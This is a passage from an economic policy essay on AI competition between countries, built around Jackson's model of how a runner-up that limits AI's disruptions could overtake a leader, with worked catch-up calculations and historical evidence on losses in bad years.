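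Shapiro replies that such control is brittle. A government that frightens people into silence does not hear their grievances, which can break out suddenly. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against pandemic lockdowns despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within about two weeks. The protests were probably not the only reason, since the virus was already spreading out of control. Police later tracked down some of the protesters.

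Surveillance also seems to harm the economy. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) compared neighboring East German counties where the Stasi, the secret police, had recruited different numbers of informers. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less, earned less and were more often unemployed. These effects would be a concern for a country that needs its people to experiment with AI and report what goes wrong.

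But brittle governments can last a long time. East Germany survived for 40 years, so a government that only has to survive a decade of competition over AI might do so. It would also need fewer loyal policemen and informers than the Stasi did, because software can do much of the watching.

For now, even the Chinese government acts as if it needs its workers' consent. It froze robotaxi permits after protests in a single city, and its October guidelines are largely meant to keep displaced workers from becoming a political problem. It would depend on workers less if robots and AI systems could run the factories and the police.

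## How much of a head start better management can make up

Wage insurance, quick accident response and careful pacing can reduce the damage AI does to a country, but they don't bring the technology sooner. Jackson's July 2026 paper on resilience to AI's damage offers the simplest way to weigh these measures against a head start in one calculation.

### Benefits minus costs

Jackson takes the metaphor of a marathon from Ding's paper for RAND and uses it for the competition that follows the sprint to advanced AI. Jackson says the winner is the country that accumulates the most benefits after subtracting the costs, which are like buckets of stones a runner has to carry.

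Jackson describes four possible futures as fires of increasing size.

| Future | What happens | Benefits against costs |
|---|---|---|
| Small fires | Most incidents hurt only the firm that caused them | Benefits far exceed costs |
| Larger or more frequent fires | Displaced workers cause serious unrest, and some failures spread | Benefits slightly exceed costs |
| Wildfire | Frequent damage spreads across industries and perhaps countries | Costs slightly exceed benefits |
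| Firestorm | Near-catastrophe, with countries hit repeatedly by incidents that others caused | Costs far exceed benefits |

Judging by the incidents so far, he thinks the small fires are probably the best case. For the two middle futures, he plots the gains of a sprint winner and of a runner-up that gets AI later, with the same benefits but 5 percent lower costs. Where benefits slightly exceed costs, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner. In the wildfire, the winner's losses keep growing while the runner-up slowly builds up a tiny gain. The curves and the 5 percent figure are illustrations, not estimates.

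Much of the saving would come from ordinary precautions. Jackson suggests limiting how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour, keeping manual controls that work when the AI fails, and designing data centers so that operators can cut off one misbehaving system without shutting down the rest.

### The date of overtaking

Let *b* be the yearly benefits of AI and *c* the yearly costs. The leader starts at time 0 and the runner-up starts *T* years later. After *t* years:

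leader's total = (b − c) × t

runner-up's total = (b − 0.95c) × (t − T)

The two totals are equal when:

t = T × (b − 0.95c) / (0.05c)

Suppose each country's benefits from AI are 1 a year, and the runner-up starts two years late but manages the disruption well enough to keep its costs 5% below the leader's. If the leader's costs are 0.9 a year, the leader keeps 0.1 and the runner-up 0.145, so the runner-up's total catches up about 6.4 years after the leader started. If the leader's costs are 0.2, the leader keeps 0.80 and the runner-up 0.81, and catching up takes 162 years. The catch-up time is proportional to the head start, so for a seven-month lead, the recent American average over China, it is about 2 years in the first case and 47 in the second.

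If costs exceed benefits, the runner-up starts out ahead, because only the leader has taken losses so far. But cutting costs by 5 percent turns a loss into a gain only if costs are between 100 and about 105 percent of benefits. If costs are higher than that, both countries lose, and both would be better off using less AI.

The size of the cost reduction matters as much as the cost share. A runner-up that cut its costs by half, rather than by 5 percent, would make up a two-year head start in 18 years even with a cost share of 0.2.

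Spreading AI more widely is another way to catch up. If a runner-up uses AI 5 percent more widely than the leader, with the same risks per use, its benefits and costs both rise by 5 percent. This adds 0.05 × (b − c) a year, where b is the yearly benefits and c the yearly costs. Better management that cuts costs by 5 percent adds 0.05 × c, which is more only when costs exceed half of the benefits. When costs are 20 percent of benefits, wider use makes up a two-year head start in 42 years, while better management takes 162.

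### How much countries lose to bad years

Nobody has measured AI's costs as a share of its benefits. The known costs, from incidents and lost job openings for young workers, are far below 90 percent of the plausible benefits. Economic history gives a rough idea of how large such losses can be. *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance* (Broadberry and Wallis, 2025) splits each country's growth in income per person into gains in years when income rose and losses in years when it fell.

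Between 1950 and 2011, years of growth added an average of 3.19 percentage points a year to the richest countries' long-run growth rate, and years of shrinking subtracted 0.37. For the poorest countries, the figures were 2.48 and 1.63. Losses therefore cancelled about 12 percent of the gains in rich countries and 66 percent in poor ones. Poor countries grew faster than rich ones in the years they grew, but they shrank more often and by more. Broadberry and Wallis attribute 64 percent of the difference in long-run growth between the two groups to the poor countries' larger losses.

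The same pattern appears over time. In 18 European and New World countries, losses in bad years offset about 44 percent of the gains in good years between 1820 and 1870, but only 6 percent between 1950 and 2008. The smaller losses account for 79 percent of the improvement in growth between the two periods.

Broadberry and Wallis find that Britain's growth improved between the first and second halves of the eighteenth century entirely because it lost less in bad years. In good years it grew more slowly than before. This is probably the best historical evidence that nations succeed by losing less. It also complicates the popular comparison, made in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), between AI and the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries began growing faster than the rest of the world. However, new technology may itself have made bad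 years milder, and poor harvests, wars and financial crises caused many of them.

By the same figures, rivals that are already stable would catch up slowly. At a cost share of 12 percent, a runner-up with a 5 percent saving would need about 300 years to make up a two-year head start. If AI brought back the instability of the mid-nineteenth century, with costs at 44 percent, the runner-up would still need more than 50 years.

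### When gains compound

Jackson's totals add up gains without compounding them, but countries reinvest what they gain. Suppose the leader grows continuously at 10 percent a year, and a runner-up that starts from the same size two years later grows at 11 percent because it loses less to disruption. The runner-up catches up 22 years after the leader starts, when 0.10 × 22 = 0.11 × 20.

Compounding by itself does not change the date of overtaking. If a country's growth is proportional to the benefits it keeps after costs, and costs take two-thirds of the benefits, a country that cuts its costs by 5 percent grows at 11 percent while its rival grows at 10. It overtakes the rival after 22 years, the same time that Jackson's formula gives for that cost share.

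A lead that speeds up the leader's growth does change the date. Jackson's illustration has costs but no such feedback, while Sytsma's model has feedback but no accidents or unrest. The simplest way to combine them is to measure the gap in logarithms, as Sytsma does, and let it widen by itself at a yearly rate *f* once the runner-up has started:

yearly change in the gap = f × gap − 0.01

The 0.01 is the runner-up's advantage of one percentage point in growth. After two years at 10 percent, the leader's gap is 0.20, which makes its economy 22 percent larger. If *f* is 5 percent, feedback adds 0.01 a year to the gap and cancels the runner-up's advantage. If *f* is higher, the runner-up falls further behind every year despite being better run. If *f* is 2.7 percent, the runner-up catches up after about 31 years, instead of 22 without feedback.

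The lead can also shrink. Lawfare's contributors argue that when the leader in AI accelerates, it often helps competitors catch up, because knowledge leaks. If copying removed 15 percent of the gap each year, the runner-up would catch up in about 11 years.

The next table applies this reasoning to a runner-up that does 5 percent better at either cutting costs or spreading AI, whichever helps it more. The diffusion account holds where spreading AI helps more, and the adaptation account holds where cutting costs helps more. If feedback is strong enough, the frontier account holds instead.

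| Costs as a share of benefits | Leader's head start | Account that wins if feedback is weak | Years to catch up without feedback | Frontier account wins if the lead widens by itself faster than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 months | Diffusion | 12 | 9% a year |
| 20% | 2 years | Diffusion | 42 | 2.5% a year |
| 67% | 7 months | Adaptation | 6 | 17% a year |
| 67% | 2 years | Adaptation | 22 | 5% a year |
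| 90% | 7 months | Adaptation | 2 | 77% a year |
| 90% | 2 years | Adaptation | 6 | 23% a year |
| Over 100% | Any | Adaptation | Ahead from the start | Does not apply, since the leader has no gain to reinvest |

With moderate learning and uptake, the loop in Sytsma's model widens a lead by about 2.7 percent a year. A runner-up could overcome that in every row except the one with 20 percent costs and a two-year head start. At 50 percent a year, Sytsma's upper limit for an intelligence explosion, it could do so only if costs were above 90 percent, or if they were 90 percent and the lead was seven months. Here, unlike in Sytsma's simulations, the length of the head start helps decide whether the lead widens, because a small lead may not outweigh the runner-up's own advantage.

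The more AI progress speeds up further progress, the more disruption it would probably cause, since faster change is harder to absorb. A well-run follower is therefore most likely to be left behind in the same conditions that are most dangerous for a badly run leading country.

### Where the calculation could go wrong

Something like Jackson's overtaking happens among firms. In *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?* (2003), the marketing researchers William Boulding and Markus Christen found that businesses that were first to market kept a larger market share but, on average, made less profit in the long run because their costs were higher. Their early profit advantage lasted about 12 to 14 years, though patents or a strong market position could extend it. Countries differ from firms, so this shows only that the pattern is possible.

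Jackson keeps each side's costs constant, but a leader can learn by copying a runner-up's good accident plan, just as a runner-up might copy the leader's model. To make up a two-year head start, the runner-up's 5 percent saving would have to last about four and a half years with costs at 0.9, and 160 years with costs at 0.2. No government seems likely to keep a management advantage for 160 years.

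Benefits will also change over time. Suppose improving technology raises both benefits and costs by 10 percent a year, and the runner-up goes through every stage two years late but with 5 percent lower costs. It never catches up unless costs exceed about four-fifths of benefits. For a seven-month delay, the threshold is a little over half. But a latecomer can learn from others' mistakes and adopt a more mature technology, so it could save much more than 5 percent.

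The runner-up's advantage is just as sensitive to the assumption that both countries get equal benefits. With costs at 0.9, the advantage disappears if the runner-up's benefits are 4.5 percent smaller than the leader's. With costs at 0.2, a shortfall of 1 percent is enough. Precautions could easily cause a shortfall of that size. If a hospital makes a doctor approve every action an agent takes, it will have fewer accidents but also save less time. Jackson acknowledges that manual backups are less efficient and cost money to maintain. Precautions that reduce the benefits much less, such as a limit on how many orders an agent can place, are the ones that would help a country catch up.

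Costs also cross borders. In 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Jackson cites estimates of more than $5 billion in losses for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide, so more than half of the damage may have fallen on other countries. If a quarter of the leader's yearly costs also hit the runner-up while it waits for the technology, the runner-up needs ten more years to make up a two-year head start, whatever the cost share.

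Spillovers most weaken the claim that a runner-up starts ahead when the leader's costs exceed its benefits. If the leader's costs are 2 percent higher than its benefits, the runner-up loses this early advantage once about 2 percent of those costs spill over to it. Jackson notes that the runner-up would then start in debt.

Development spending works in the runner-up's favor. Jackson puts American investment in advanced AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Suppose AI brings a country $1 trillion a year in benefits and $200 billion in costs. A two-year head start is then worth $1.6 trillion, and a leader that spent that much more than its rival on development would be no better off than the rival when the rival began to benefit from AI. This mainly helps countries that never joined the race, since a country that raced and lost also spent heavily.

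The most serious omission is what the leader might do with its lead. Jackson expects any monopoly on AI to break down, because other countries have strong reasons to get access. But if the leader kept the runner-up out for ten years instead of two, catching up would take 32 years instead of 6.4, even with costs at 0.9. If the leader could disarm its rival, the contest would end.

A leader may struggle to find partners for such a blockade. In an example from Forethought's essay, 100 people each control an equal share of the world's output. If growth keeps speeding up, 51 of them could stop trading with the other 49 and outgrow them. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, so allies who foresee this may refuse to join the first exclusion. The essay suggests that a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear.

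Jackson also sets aside the possibility that rivals will try to sabotage a monopoly they cannot break. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) address this danger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race that threatens American security. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict, drawing on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Jackson presents his proposal as a companion to theirs, for the longer contest after someone has reached advanced AI.
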